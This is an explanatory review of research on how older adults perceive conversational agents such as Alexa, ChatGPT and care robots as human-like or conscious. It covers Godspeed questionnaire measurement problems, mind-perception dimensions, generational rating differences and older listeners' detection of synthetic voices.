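# Perceived human-likeness and attributed consciousness in conversational agents used by older adults

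## What it means for an agent to seem human-like or conscious

A conversational agent is a system that people talk to in ordinary language, by voice or by text, such as a smart speaker, chatbot or talking companion device. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether older adults see these agents as like a person, or as aware or able to feel, and how those judgements affect the way people trust and use them. "Older adults" usually means people aged about 60 or over, though the minimum age varies between studies from 58 to 70. The research concerns what users perceive and believe, and surveys of users cannot establish whether any AI system is in fact conscious.

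Conversational agents differ in how they produce replies and in whether they have a body. A scripted assistant, such as the Alexa of the 2010s on an Amazon smart speaker, matches a spoken request to one of a fixed set of functions (a timer, a song, a shopping list) and answers largely with lines its designers prepared. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and composes each reply afresh. It can hold an open-ended conversation and adapt its style to the user. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, argue that these abilities strengthen the sense of a social presence, and they warn that a fluent reply may still be wrong. Talking robots, such as the tabletop companion ElliQ, also give the user something to look at. New York State's Office for the Aging has rolled out more than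 800 ElliQ robots for older people, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026). Because of these differences, older findings, such as those from a 2019 study of a smart speaker, may not hold for newer chatbots.

Chatbot use among older adults is growing from a low base. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 23% of US adults aged 65 and over said they use AI chatbots, compared with 12% in 2024 on a slightly different question. About as many (24%) had a smart speaker. A fifth of the age group used chatbots to search for information, and 1% used them for companionship.

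### One user and her smart speaker

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and all used computers, phones or tablets less than once a day. One participant, a 75-year-old woman, responded to the device in ways that seem hard to reconcile. She said "please" and "thank you" to it, as five of the seven participants did, and called it "her" and "a phantom friend", but she also said she knew "that's not a real person".

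The woman explained that she called Alexa "her" because saying the name aloud would have woken the device, so the pronoun is weak evidence that she believed someone was there. Another participant, aged 65, said that she thanked Alexa because her mother had raised her to say thank you. Such courtesy is also weak evidence, because people often respond socially to machines without holding any belief about them. Only in saying that Alexa was not a "real person" did the first woman express a belief about it. She might still have thought that Alexa could feel, since most people think that dogs feel without thinking that they are people.

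### Five things to keep apart

Researchers often conflate what a machine is like with how its users perceive it. In robotics, for example, "anthropomorphism" can refer either to a robot's human-looking face or to the thoughts people attribute to the robot. Phillips and de Visser (2026) object to this conflation in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* and distinguish a robot's design from what people infer about it. Further distinctions are helpful for questions about consciousness.

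*Human-like cues* are properties of the agent, such as a first name, a warm voice or the use of "I". *Perceived human-likeness* is how much the agent seems like a person to the user. *Anthropomorphism* is the user's attribution of human characteristics, motives or feelings to the agent. *Attributed consciousness* is the user's judgement that the agent is aware or has experiences, and *actual consciousness* is whether the agent is in fact aware or has experiences.

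An agent's human-like cues and its perceived human-likeness usually go together, but perceived human-likeness can rise or fall while the cues stay the same. In a three-week study by Pradhan and colleagues, the Echo Dot kept the same voice and name throughout. A man of 65 first described it as like talking to "a person or companion" but ended by calling it "a good object to have", while a woman of 71 who had felt odd talking to a machine came to think of it as "an invisible friend".

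In discussing anthropomorphism, Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot whose "eyes" shift and fix on people as human eyes do. An engineer may know that the eyes play no part in the robot's vision and are there to put people at ease. The engineer can then find the eyes strikingly human without attributing anything human to the robot. The reverse happens when someone complains that the printer is sulking. The printer does not resemble a person, but the speaker attributes a mood to it.

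If the robot with eyes backs away as somebody approaches, one onlooker may think it is frightened and another may think it is polite. Both are anthropomorphising, but only the first has attributed a feeling to it, since a person can consider a machine polite without believing it has an inner life. People can also attribute consciousness to something that does not seem human, such as a dog.

Whether an agent is actually conscious is a separate question from whether it has human-like cues or seems human-like or conscious to people. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* (Chella, 2026) describes a care robot that tells an older person "I am worried about you". This sentence is a human-like cue that may make the robot seem more like a person, and the listener may hear real concern in it. But it is weak evidence that the robot feels anything, because a script or a training process could produce the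 same words. Chella also warns of the opposite mistake, in which people overlook experiences in a future system because it lacks the familiar human cues.

### Agency and experience

Attributed consciousness is more complex than a yes-or-no judgement. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied what kinds of mind people see in different kinds of thing. Their online surveys presented 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, a five-month-old infant, adult humans, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. On that one measure, respondents compared the two characters in each of the 78 possible pairs, using a five-point scale. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

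Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the 13 characters. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance. The first was *experience*, the capacity to feel and sense, marked most clearly by hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second was *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, with self-control, morality and memory at its core. An infant scored high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse.

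Respondents had read that Kismet picked up social signals from people and answered with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles". In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) summarise its position as moderate on agency and joint lowest, with God, on experience. This describes a mind that can do some things but feels almost nothing, and someone might plausibly see a smart speaker that remembers the shopping list in the same way.

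The result may not hold for older users of present-day agents, because respondents averaged 30 years of age and the robot they judged, Kismet, babbled rather than conversing as a modern chatbot does. A low score also does not mean that respondents thought the robot lacked a capacity, since they only judged which of two characters had more of it.

The study also shows why ratings of how "conscious" something is are hard to interpret. The survey on consciousness asked which character was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". In their supplementary material, Gray and colleagues report how strongly each capacity was associated with each dimension, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Hunger scored 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while consciousness scored 0.71 and 0.69. People who call a machine conscious may therefore mean that it feels, that it thinks and keeps track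 of things, or some mixture, and a single rating cannot show which. The Godspeed questionnaire, a widely used set of rating scales for robots, includes such a rating, running from unconscious to conscious.

Agency and experience are linked to different moral judgments. Respondents' judgments of which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Their judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. By extension, an older person might blame an assistant for a missed medication reminder if they see agency in it, and might hesitate to throw it away if they see experience in it.

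These ratings measure what respondents believe about a character and have no bearing on what the character really feels. The man in a vegetative state was rated around the middle on experience, which Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) interprets as disagreement among respondents about whether he was capable of it.

### Why some people anthropomorphise more than others

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the main theory of this variation. It proposes that anthropomorphism depends on three things: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much a person wants to understand and predict the agent, and how much that person wants company. Age is not one of the three, so the theory makes predictions about older people only through their circumstances, which vary widely.

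People know more about humans than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. A name, a voice or a returned "good morning" can prompt them to do this. Knowledge about machines can weaken this tendency, and Phillips and de Visser expect people to attribute less to robots as they learn how robots work. On this account, someone with little experience of computers should anthropomorphise more and a retired programmer of 80 should do so less, whether or not they live alone. Cucciniello and colleagues cite a two-week study by Stafford and colleagues in a retirement village that fits this account: the residents who chose to use a robot knew more about computers and attributed less agency to robots. But these residents selected themselves and already liked robots better, so the study cannot show that knowing about computers lowered the attribution.

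People also anthropomorphise because they want to understand and predict what things do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a puzzling device as though it had intentions gives its user a way to explain what it did and guess what it will do next. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies by varying how unpredictable a non-human agent seemed, and found that people anthropomorphised more when this motivation was stronger. An assistant that plays the wrong song for no visible reason is more puzzling to a newcomer than to someone who guesses that the microphone didn't pick up the request clearly, so inexperience should again raise anthropomorphism. Living alone might add a little, because there is nobody else in the house to ask.

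Pradhan and colleagues looked for this second influence among their seven participants and found no clear evidence of it, even though all seven were newcomers. If anything, puzzling or poor replies seem to have had the opposite effect. When Alexa's chat feature did not respond to what they had said, one participant concluded that it was an object, and another concluded that she was talking to a program.

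The need for company is the factor people most readily associate with old age, and the one most open to misuse. Zhou and colleagues distinguish social isolation, which is a scarcity of contacts, from loneliness, which is a gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Many older adults have strong social networks, and many people who live alone are not lonely. Epley and colleagues' factor is the desire for company, so it predicts more anthropomorphism in an older person who lives alone and misses company, but no increase in one who lives alone contentedly. It does not predict any effect of inexperience with computers.

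The want can also be specific. The 65-year-old who thanked Alexa out of habit spent her evenings in the lobby with neighbours, and they all said goodnight to one another. She still liked hearing Alexa say goodnight once she was in her pyjamas, because after a long marriage she missed "the little things". Pradhan and colleagues suggest that Alexa seemed human-like to her while it met that need and might seem like an object again afterwards.

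Their study illustrates the theory but is a weaker test of it. Six of the seven participants lived alone and all seven had little experience of computers, so the study cannot show which circumstance mattered more. The researchers also brought in the three factors to interpret interviews they had already begun to analyse. Two earlier studies they cite, by Purington and colleagues and by Lopatovska and Williams, found more personification of Alexa in households with several people, which does not fit a simple link between personification and living alone. But both studies treated pronouns such as "she" as a sign of personification, so they would have counted the woman who said "her" to avoid activating Alexa as personifying it.

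## How perceived human-likeness is measured

Most studies of perceived human-likeness rely on questionnaires that people fill in after using an agent. One of the most widely used is the Godspeed questionnaire. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced it in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* to help engineers compare robots. It has five short scales, one for each concept in the title ("animacy" is how alive the robot seems). Researchers have since used the anthropomorphism scale to measure how human-like chatbots seem.

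### The five items

Each item on the anthropomorphism scale is a pair of opposite descriptions with the numbers 1 to 5 between them, and the respondent picks a number. *Fake–natural* is about how genuine the agent seems, and *machinelike–humanlike* is about how much it resembles a person. *Unconscious–conscious* is the only item about the agent's inner life. *Artificial–lifelike* also appears on the animacy scale, because Bartneck and colleagues consider being alive an essential part of being human-like. *Moving rigidly–moving elegantly* describes how a body moves.

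Researchers average the five answers, normally giving each the same weight, as Bartneck confirms on the questionnaire's web page. A higher average means that the agent seemed more human-like. The 2009 article recommends mixing in dummy pairs, such as optimistic–pessimistic, so that respondents do not guess the questionnaire's purpose. It also warns against treating a score as an absolute value, since culture, personality and experience with robots may influence it. A score of 3.4 means little by itself, but a designer can compare it with the score of another version of the same robot.

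The movement item is awkward for a smart speaker or a chatbot because respondents have to decide what, if anything, is moving. *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021) used a five-item version with 58 people aged 18 to 56 who exchanged written messages with Replika, a companion chatbot, for two weeks. Other researchers replace the movement item. The studies of HeartBot, a health chatbot discussed below, use a pair about being rigid or adaptive. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) uses incompetent–competent, which comes from Godspeed's intelligence scale, so an agent can score higher on human-likeness just because respondents find it competent.

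### Two users with the same average

Suppose that two people rate the same talking assistant as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Item | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake–natural | 5 | 3 |
| Machinelike–humanlike | 4 | 3 |
| Unconscious–conscious | 1 | 5 |
| Artificial–lifelike | 3 | 3 |
| Moving rigidly–moving elegantly | 4 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.4** | **3.4** |

User A rates the assistant as completely natural and not at all conscious. User B gives it the highest possible rating for consciousness and a middling rating on every other item. Their averages are identical, even though their consciousness ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. If the researchers drop the movement item because the assistant has no body, A's average falls to 3.25 and B's rises to 3.5, so B now appears to find the assistant more human-like than A does.

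Averages can hide the same kind of disagreement between groups. *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones* compares three versions of an AI partner for creative work and gives only the average for each Godspeed scale. Two versions scored 2.93 for anthropomorphism. Their users may have given similar ratings for consciousness, or one group may have rated it higher and naturalness lower. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024) is more informative because it gives results for individual items. The small humanoid robot Nao averaged 3.7 on fake–natural but 3.0 on artificial–lifelike.

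Drawing conclusions about attributed consciousness from this scale therefore requires the scores for each item. It also requires the spread of the answers, because an average of 3 for consciousness could mean that everyone answered 3 or that half answered 1 and half answered 5.

### Why a high alpha does not solve the problem

Researchers usually justify averaging the items by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that reflects how closely people's answers to different items rise and fall together. Its maximum is 1, and researchers commonly require at least 0.7. Bartneck and colleagues report values between 0.86 and 0.93 for the anthropomorphism scale, but alpha can be high even if the consciousness item is unrelated to the others.

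When the items have similar variances, alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If four of the five items correlate with one another at 0.8 and the consciousness item correlates with none of them, six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 0.8 and four have a correlation of zero. The average correlation is then 0.48, and alpha is 2.4 / 2.92, or 0.82. Most researchers would accept that alpha and average the items, even though how natural someone found the agent would not help predict how conscious they thought it was.

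Alpha also ignores differences between items' average ratings. If three users rate an agent 3, 4 and 5 for naturalness and 1, 2 and 3 for consciousness, the two items correlate perfectly, even though every user rated consciousness two points lower than naturalness.

Longer questionnaires also tend to have higher alphas. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the overall alpha for the Godspeed scales and a satisfaction questionnaire was 0.97. Alpha can therefore be high even when the items measure different things, such as safety, lifelikeness and satisfaction.

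### 178 older people and the TIAGo robot

Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and Suwalska (2023), in *The Godspeed Questionnaire Series in the Assessment of the Social Robot TIAGo*, used the questionnaire with 178 people in Poland aged 60 or over, with an average age of 75. Most lived in care homes, and the rest attended day centres in Poznan. After the researchers introduced the project and TIAGo, a humanoid robot, participants could operate the robot in sessions of 90 to 150 minutes. They then filled in a Polish version of the questionnaire.

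| Scale | Cronbach's alpha | Average, ages 60–79 (118 people) | Average, ages 80 and over (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.75 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Animacy | 0.87 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Likeability | 0.94 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.90 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety | 0.75 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Participants liked the robot TIAGo and thought it intelligent, but did not find it especially human-like. More than half gave the top score on every likeability and intelligence item, while average anthropomorphism scores were near the middle of the scale. Tobis and colleagues conclude that older people can accept a robot that they do not find very human or alive.

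The small differences between the two age groups were not statistically significant. Anthropomorphism scores also did not differ significantly between people who found new technology easy to use and those who did not. The theory of Epley and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggests that people who know less about machines should anthropomorphise more. The averages differed in that direction (3.1 for those less at ease with technology, 2.9 for the others), but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, and being at ease with devices is only a rough sign of knowing how a robot works.

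The article gives only averages for the whole anthropomorphism scale, so it cannot show how conscious TIAGo seemed. An average of 3 is possible even if nearly everybody chose "unconscious", provided they rated the robot's movement and naturalness highly enough.

The alpha of 0.75 for anthropomorphism is below the range of 0.86 to 0.93 that *How Can I Assist You Today?* gives for a 2020 review by Stroessner, although Tobis and colleagues describe their alphas as similar to those in the review. The five items seem to have been less consistent with one another for these older Polish respondents. Perhaps they understood some of the items differently, but the robot or the translation could equally be responsible. Only the item scores could help to narrow down the cause.

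### When a high score is supposed to mean "mechanical"

Readers also need to know which end of the scale counts as human. In *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied US women aged 25 and over who learned about heart attacks by text message. A nurse texted 171 of them, and HeartBot, a chatbot with scripted replies, texted another 92. The women rated the messages on a seven-point version of the Godspeed scale. According to the article, 1 meant "natural" and 7 meant "fake", and higher scores meant the messages seemed more mechanical.

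The nurse's messages averaged 5.86 and HeartBot's averaged 5.19. The article probably describes the scoring backwards, because by its description these averages would mean that the women found the nurse more mechanical than the chatbot. Kim and colleagues conclude the opposite, and the women's other answers support that conclusion. In the nurse's group, 84% called the conversation natural or very natural, compared with 59% in HeartBot's group.

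Fukuoka, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeat the description in *Short-Term Efficacy of the Artificial Intelligence HeartBot II in Increasing Awareness*, their plan for a trial of a successor that runs on a large language model. They list the pairs in the original order, with "fake" before "natural", but still describe higher scores as more mechanical. They expect to publish results in 2027. A reader can convert a reversed seven-point score by subtracting it from 8, but first has to know that it is reversed.

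Godspeed's safety scale has a similar problem. A higher score on its last item, which runs from "quiescent" to "surprised", indicates a less comfortable user, but a higher score on the anxious–relaxed item indicates a more comfortable one. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* describes reversing the surprise item before calculating a score, and Bartneck has confirmed to users of the questionnaire that some items need to be reversed.

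### What "conscious" means to a respondent

Even a correctly scored consciousness item is hard to interpret because "conscious" has several ordinary meanings. It can mean awake, aware of something ("conscious of the time"), deliberate ("a conscious decision") or able to feel. One respondent might give a smart speaker a 4 because it wakes up when it hears its name. Another might give a robot a 4 because it seems to notice people or to choose its route around the furniture. Neither respondent need believe that the machine can feel pain. This fits Gray and colleagues' finding that judgements of consciousness were associated about equally with experience and agency.

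The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A 3 might mean that the respondent thinks the agent is half conscious, doesn't know, or finds the question silly but has to answer it. User B's 5 in the invented example could also mean that User B believes the assistant has feelings, or only that it pays attention.

Translation adds further differences. Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, counts translations of the questionnaire into 19 languages. The German version of the item contrasts "has no consciousness" with "has a consciousness", which is closer to a question about what the robot is than how it is behaving. In the Arabic version, the word for "conscious" is nearer in meaning to "aware" or "perceiving". The Dutch version pairs an adjective, *onbewust* ("unconscious" or "unaware"), with the phrase "has a consciousness", so its two ends are not quite opposites.

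Translation sometimes changes what an item is about. On the intelligence scale, the Dutch and Chinese versions of "sensible" on Bartneck's web page use words that mean "sensitive", so respondents could take an item about good judgement to be about feelings.

Tobis and colleagues translated their questionnaire more carefully than most researchers do. Two people independently translated it into Polish, a third translated the agreed version back into English, and five older people checked that they could understand it. None of the five had any comments, which suggests that the Polish wording was clear, but people can find a word clear and still interpret it differently. Asking respondents to explain their consciousness ratings aloud would be a better check.

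### Whether the scale is valid, and for whom

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its developers say it measures. The HRI Scale Database at George Mason University publishes expert reviews of questionnaires for research on people and robots. Its review *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives Godspeed a score of 23%. The reviewers found that the 2009 article reported reliability, but they found no analysis of whether the items form five separate groups and no test of validity. The database gives 92% to the Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism and 85% to the Robotic Social Attributes Scale.

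These percentages reflect how thoroughly a scale's developers tested it and reported their work, so a low one does not prove that the scale fails. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their own testing. They argued that the questionnaire had suitable content because experts had carried out the studies behind it, and they invited psychologists to validate it further. It remains unclear whether anthropomorphism and animacy are separate. The two scales share an item, and another Polish version that Tobis and colleagues describe merges them.

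For research on ageing, the most important question is whether the scale works the same way for older and younger adults. No published study appears to have tested this. The 2009 article does not include such a test. Tobis and colleagues had no younger participants and based their validation on internal consistency alone. Comparing the two groups' average scores does not answer the question, because the comparison is valid only if both groups understand the items alike.

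A proper test would check whether older and younger people who find an agent equally human-like overall rate particular items differently. Suppose older respondents rate consciousness two points higher only because they take "conscious" to mean "awake". Their average on the five-item scale would rise by 0.4, twice the gap between the two age groups in the TIAGo study, even if both groups believed the same things about the agent's inner life.

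### Other questionnaires

The simplest way to find out whether people think an assistant can feel is to ask them about feeling. Scales of agency and experience do this with separate items for mental capacities, such as feeling pain or remembering things. They can show that a user thinks Alexa remembers but does not suffer, which a single rating of consciousness cannot. Having users rate one agent at a time, with an option for "not at all", comes closer to measuring what they believe than the paired comparisons that Gray and colleagues used.

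Some researchers use "agency" to mean the capacity to plan and act, but *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* uses a scale on which an AI system has agency if its intentions go beyond what its programmers and owners dictate. An older user who says that Alexa keeps track of her appointments, but only because Amazon programmed it to, would rate its agency high in the first sense and low in the second.

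Another questionnaire, the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, includes a direct question about consciousness. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes how respondents rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which "the average robot" has consciousness, and answer similar questions about animals and natural things. The total measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise and reveals little about how they see a particular device in their home. In the Replika study, the correlation between a similar measure of general tendency and how human-like people found the chatbot was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 58.

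For agents that only speak, the Partner Modelling Questionnaire is a better fit than Godspeed. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (*The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, 2023) started with 51 pairs of adjectives and 390 respondents, then cut the list to 18 pairs after testing it on two more samples. Nine pairs concern competence and dependability, three concern flexibility, and six concern human-likeness: human-like/machine-like, life-like/tool-like, warm/cold, empathetic/apathetic, personal/generic and social/transactional. They checked that the pairs formed these three groups and that people gave similar answers after 4 and 12 weeks. The HRI Scale Database entry *Partner Modeling Questionnaire (PMQ)* (2025) lists both reliability and validity as tested.

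None of the questionnaire's 18 pairs mentions movement or consciousness. This makes it a more specific measure of how human-like an agent's conversation seems, but it cannot show whether users think the agent is conscious. Even a rating of "empathetic" is uncertain evidence that they do, since people can use the word to describe a manner of speaking as well as real concern.

Social presence scales measure the sense of being with someone. In the Replika study, users rated how much they felt "as if it were an intelligent being" on a scale from 1 to 10. The words "as if" make this a rating of how the conversation felt, so a user could answer 10 while being certain that Replika was only a program. Presence and Godspeed anthropomorphism correlated at 0.67 in that study, so the two overlap considerably but are not interchangeable.

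The Artificial-Social-Agent questionnaire measures many such impressions at once. It covers 19 constructs and comes in versions of 24 and 90 items. *Mandarin Chinese translation of the Artificial-Social-Agent questionnaire instrument* (Li, Fitrianie and colleagues, 2023) provides a version for Mandarin speakers. The long version might tire a frail respondent, and the short one has barely more than one item per construct, so researchers again face the problem of interpreting a single rating.

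### Open questions and interviews

Kim and colleagues directly asked the women in their study whether they thought they had been texting with a human or a chatbot. In the group texting with HeartBot, 34% said a human, and in the group texting with a nurse, 26% said a chatbot. A woman who believed a person was writing to her had good reason to rate her correspondent as conscious on the Godspeed questionnaire. Without the direct question, researchers could mistake her rating for a belief about machines.

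An open question lets people give their reasons, as when Cohn and colleagues asked whether a system was like a real person and why. A rating scale would record "No, it has no feelings" and "no, it talks too formally" as the same answer, though they express different beliefs. But people mention only what occurs to them, so an answer that discusses only an assistant's voice doesn't show whether the person thinks it has feelings.

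Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions, which is how Pradhan and colleagues learned why one woman called Alexa "her". A rating scale would not have revealed her reason. But interview studies are usually small, and the interviewer's questions can suggest ideas to participants. Older people may also play down an attachment to a machine for fear of seeming foolish. Bartneck and colleagues similarly worry that people may answer questionnaires in whatever way seems socially acceptable.

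### Behaviour

Observing behaviour avoids some of these problems. Bartneck and colleagues consider it potentially more reliable and objective than questionnaires, but add that it does not reveal every inner state. For example, the Echo Dot users' pronouns and politeness were weak evidence of what they believed.

Subtler features of speech are no easier to interpret. People often adopt their conversation partner's words, and in some experiments they have done so more with computers than with other people. Researchers have taken this as a sign that speakers consider the machine a poor listener. Doyle and colleagues point out that experiments have not found the effect consistently, and that speakers may adjust their words just to make themselves understood. An older man who speaks slowly and loudly to his smart speaker may think it is stupid, or he may have found that it recognizes his speech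 better that way.

People's behaviour towards an agent can also differ from what they say about it. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as a human hand, a humanoid robot hand and a three-pronged gripper pointed to things. Participants used the pointing of the human and humanoid hands but ignored the gripper's, and these differences were not directly associated with how much they said they trusted each one. Merwin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated emergency, in which most people followed a robot towards the exit even though they could report that it had already guided them badly.

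## Whether older adults see more human-likeness than younger adults do

Older adults tend to find chatbots and synthetic voices more human-like than younger adults do, but the size of the gap depends on the task. Some researchers ask people to rate how human-like a system is when they know it is a machine, so a high rating doesn't mean they mistook it for a person. Others test for that mistake by playing a mix of human and synthetic voices and asking listeners to pick out the synthetic ones.

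### Four generations and a simulated chatbot

Cohn and colleagues compared ratings from 1,485 US adults in four generations: Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), Millennials (27 to 42), Generation X (43 to 57) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77). Each group had between 352 and 380 members, and the Baby Boomers' average age was 67.

Participants used a simulated language model. They clicked a button to send it a prewritten question, such as whether someone taking Tylenol should also take Topamax. Three dots appeared, followed by a prewritten answer. Each person did this 20 times, with questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. About half only read the answers, and the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants then rated how natural, human-like, conscious, lifelike and competent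 the system seemed, on five-point Godspeed items.

Cohn and colleagues added the five ratings to give a total out of 25. Gen Z's total was 1.14 points below the average of the four groups, while the Millennials' was 0.46 above it and the Baby Boomers' 0.47 above it. Because the four differences must sum to zero, Generation X was about 0.21 above the average, which was not statistically significant. Baby Boomers therefore scored the system 1.61 points higher than Gen Z did, or about a third of a point per item, but only 0.01 points higher than Millennials. A typical 67-year-old thus gave much the same total as a typical person in their thirties, and the main difference was between Gen Z and the three older groups.

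Hearing the voice raised the total, with no sign that the effect differed between generations. Whether the agent called itself "I" or "the system" made no detectable difference at any age.

The generations also differed in other ways. For example, 341 of the 380 Baby Boomers identified as white, compared with 177 of the 352 people in Gen Z. When Cohn and colleagues adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender, the results for Gen Z and Baby Boomers remained significant, but the Millennials' higher total was no longer significant.

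### The five ratings

The pattern varied by item. For each item, Cohn and colleagues modeled age both as a continuous number and as separate generational groups, and kept whichever model fitted the answers better.

| Rating | Result | Coefficient | Still significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Rose with age | 0.19 | No |
| Lifelike | Rose with age | 0.15 | No |
| Human-like | Rose with age | 0.15 | No |
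| Natural | Gen Z lower, Millennials higher | −0.32, +0.25 | No |
| Conscious | Gen Z lower, Millennials higher | −0.39, +0.25 | Gen Z only |

The coefficients are changes in the log odds of giving a higher rating. In the first three rows, they are changes per standard deviation of age, roughly 18 years. By this estimate, a 67-year-old's odds of giving a higher rating for human-likeness were nearly 50% greater than a 22-year-old's. In the last two rows, the coefficients compare one generation with the average of all four generations.

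Baby Boomers did not differ significantly from the average on the natural and conscious items. The four coefficients for consciousness must sum to zero, so those for Generation X and Baby Boomers add up to 0.14. Together, the two older generations were therefore slightly above the average and clearly above Generation Z. These coefficients only compare generations with one another, so they do not show whether older people thought the system was conscious. They would be the same whether most people had chosen the "unconscious" or the "conscious" end of the scale.

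Cohn and colleagues suggest that Gen Z's low total may reflect their views about consciousness in particular, since that was the only item on which Gen Z's lower rating remained significant after the adjustment. This is weak evidence, because Gen Z's coefficient for naturalness was nearly as large, and two results do not necessarily differ when one is significant and the other narrowly misses significance. Gen Z's low total also partly reflects the competence item, since ratings of competence rose with age.

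The study has other limitations as evidence about older users. Participants did not hold a conversation with the system or ask it their own questions. The data first appeared in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), which did not analyse age. The ages given for each generation imply that the researchers collected the data in about 2023. The original sample included people up to the age of 90, but the later analysis left out everyone over 77 because there were too few to form a group. The later analysis also gives the Millennials' average age as 24.7, which is impossible for people aged 27 to 42 and is presumably a misprint.

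All the participants had used voice technology before. According to Epley and colleagues' theory, older people who have never used it should be among the most likely to anthropomorphise, so the study may understate the difference between older and younger adults in general.

### Whether the system was like a real person

Participants also explained in a sentence whether they thought the system was like a real person. Cohn and colleagues analysed 400 of these explanations, 100 from each generation. Nearly half (198) mentioned the system's conversational style, 106 expressed a fixed belief about what machines can or cannot be, 102 mentioned the quality of the system's answers, and 39 discussed its knowledge or the source of its information.

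Baby Boomers gave different reasons. One wrote that the system seemed like a real person because the "voice sounded real and not robot like". Another wrote, "No it's more like a search engine". They were describing the system's sound and function, and neither mentioned whether it could feel or was aware. A Gen Z participant did address consciousness, writing that robots and AI "will never be conscious like the children of God".

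Older participants were less likely to mention the quality of the answers, and Millennials were the most likely to appeal to a fixed belief. Age had no detectable effect on how often people described the system's style as robotic or not robotic. People who had heard the voice commented on this more often than people who had only read the text, even though the voice raised ratings of human-likeness on average.

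Cohn and colleagues chose half of each generation's answers from people who had given the system low total scores and half from people who had given it high ones, so the answers cannot show how many older people thought the system was like a person.

### Telling synthetic voices from human ones

The age gap has been much larger when listeners have to identify a synthetic voice. In 2023, Björn Herrmann of Baycrest, a geriatric care and research centre in Toronto, reported an early comparison of how adults aged 54 to 72 and adults aged 20 to 38 responded to modern text-to-speech voices. The older group found the voices more natural and more human-like. They were also less likely to notice a synthetic voice when nobody had told them to expect one, and worse at telling synthetic voices from human ones when asked to. Herrmann warned in Baycrest's announcement (2023) that older people might be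 at greater risk of being taken advantage of.

Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, repeated the comparison in three experiments with a total of 332 people. The older groups were aged 53 to 79 and averaged about 61, so many participants in them were younger than most definitions of an older adult. Participants listened to short sentences, some recorded by people and others generated by Google's WaveNet synthesiser. They typed what they heard and judged whether each voice was human or computer-generated. The analysis included only sentences that a participant had typed perfectly, so the results do not simply reflect trouble making out the words.

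The older groups called the synthetic voices human more often than the younger groups did, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. They were no more likely to call the human voices human, and in the last experiment they were slightly less likely to. This rules out a general tendency among older listeners to answer "human" more often.

### What newer voices have done to the gap

The age gap seems to depend on whether a voice still has audible flaws. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) tested how well people in the United States, Germany and China could detect AI-generated text, images and recorded speech. According to the researchers, the German synthetic speech sounded more robotic than the rest, and it was the only material that people detected much more often than chance. It also produced the clearest age difference, with estimated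 accuracy falling steadily with age from 69% to 51%. US participants were right about English speech only 51% of the time, and age made little difference, although a quarter of them were 65 or over. Younger participants were also close to guessing, which left little room for older ones to do worse.

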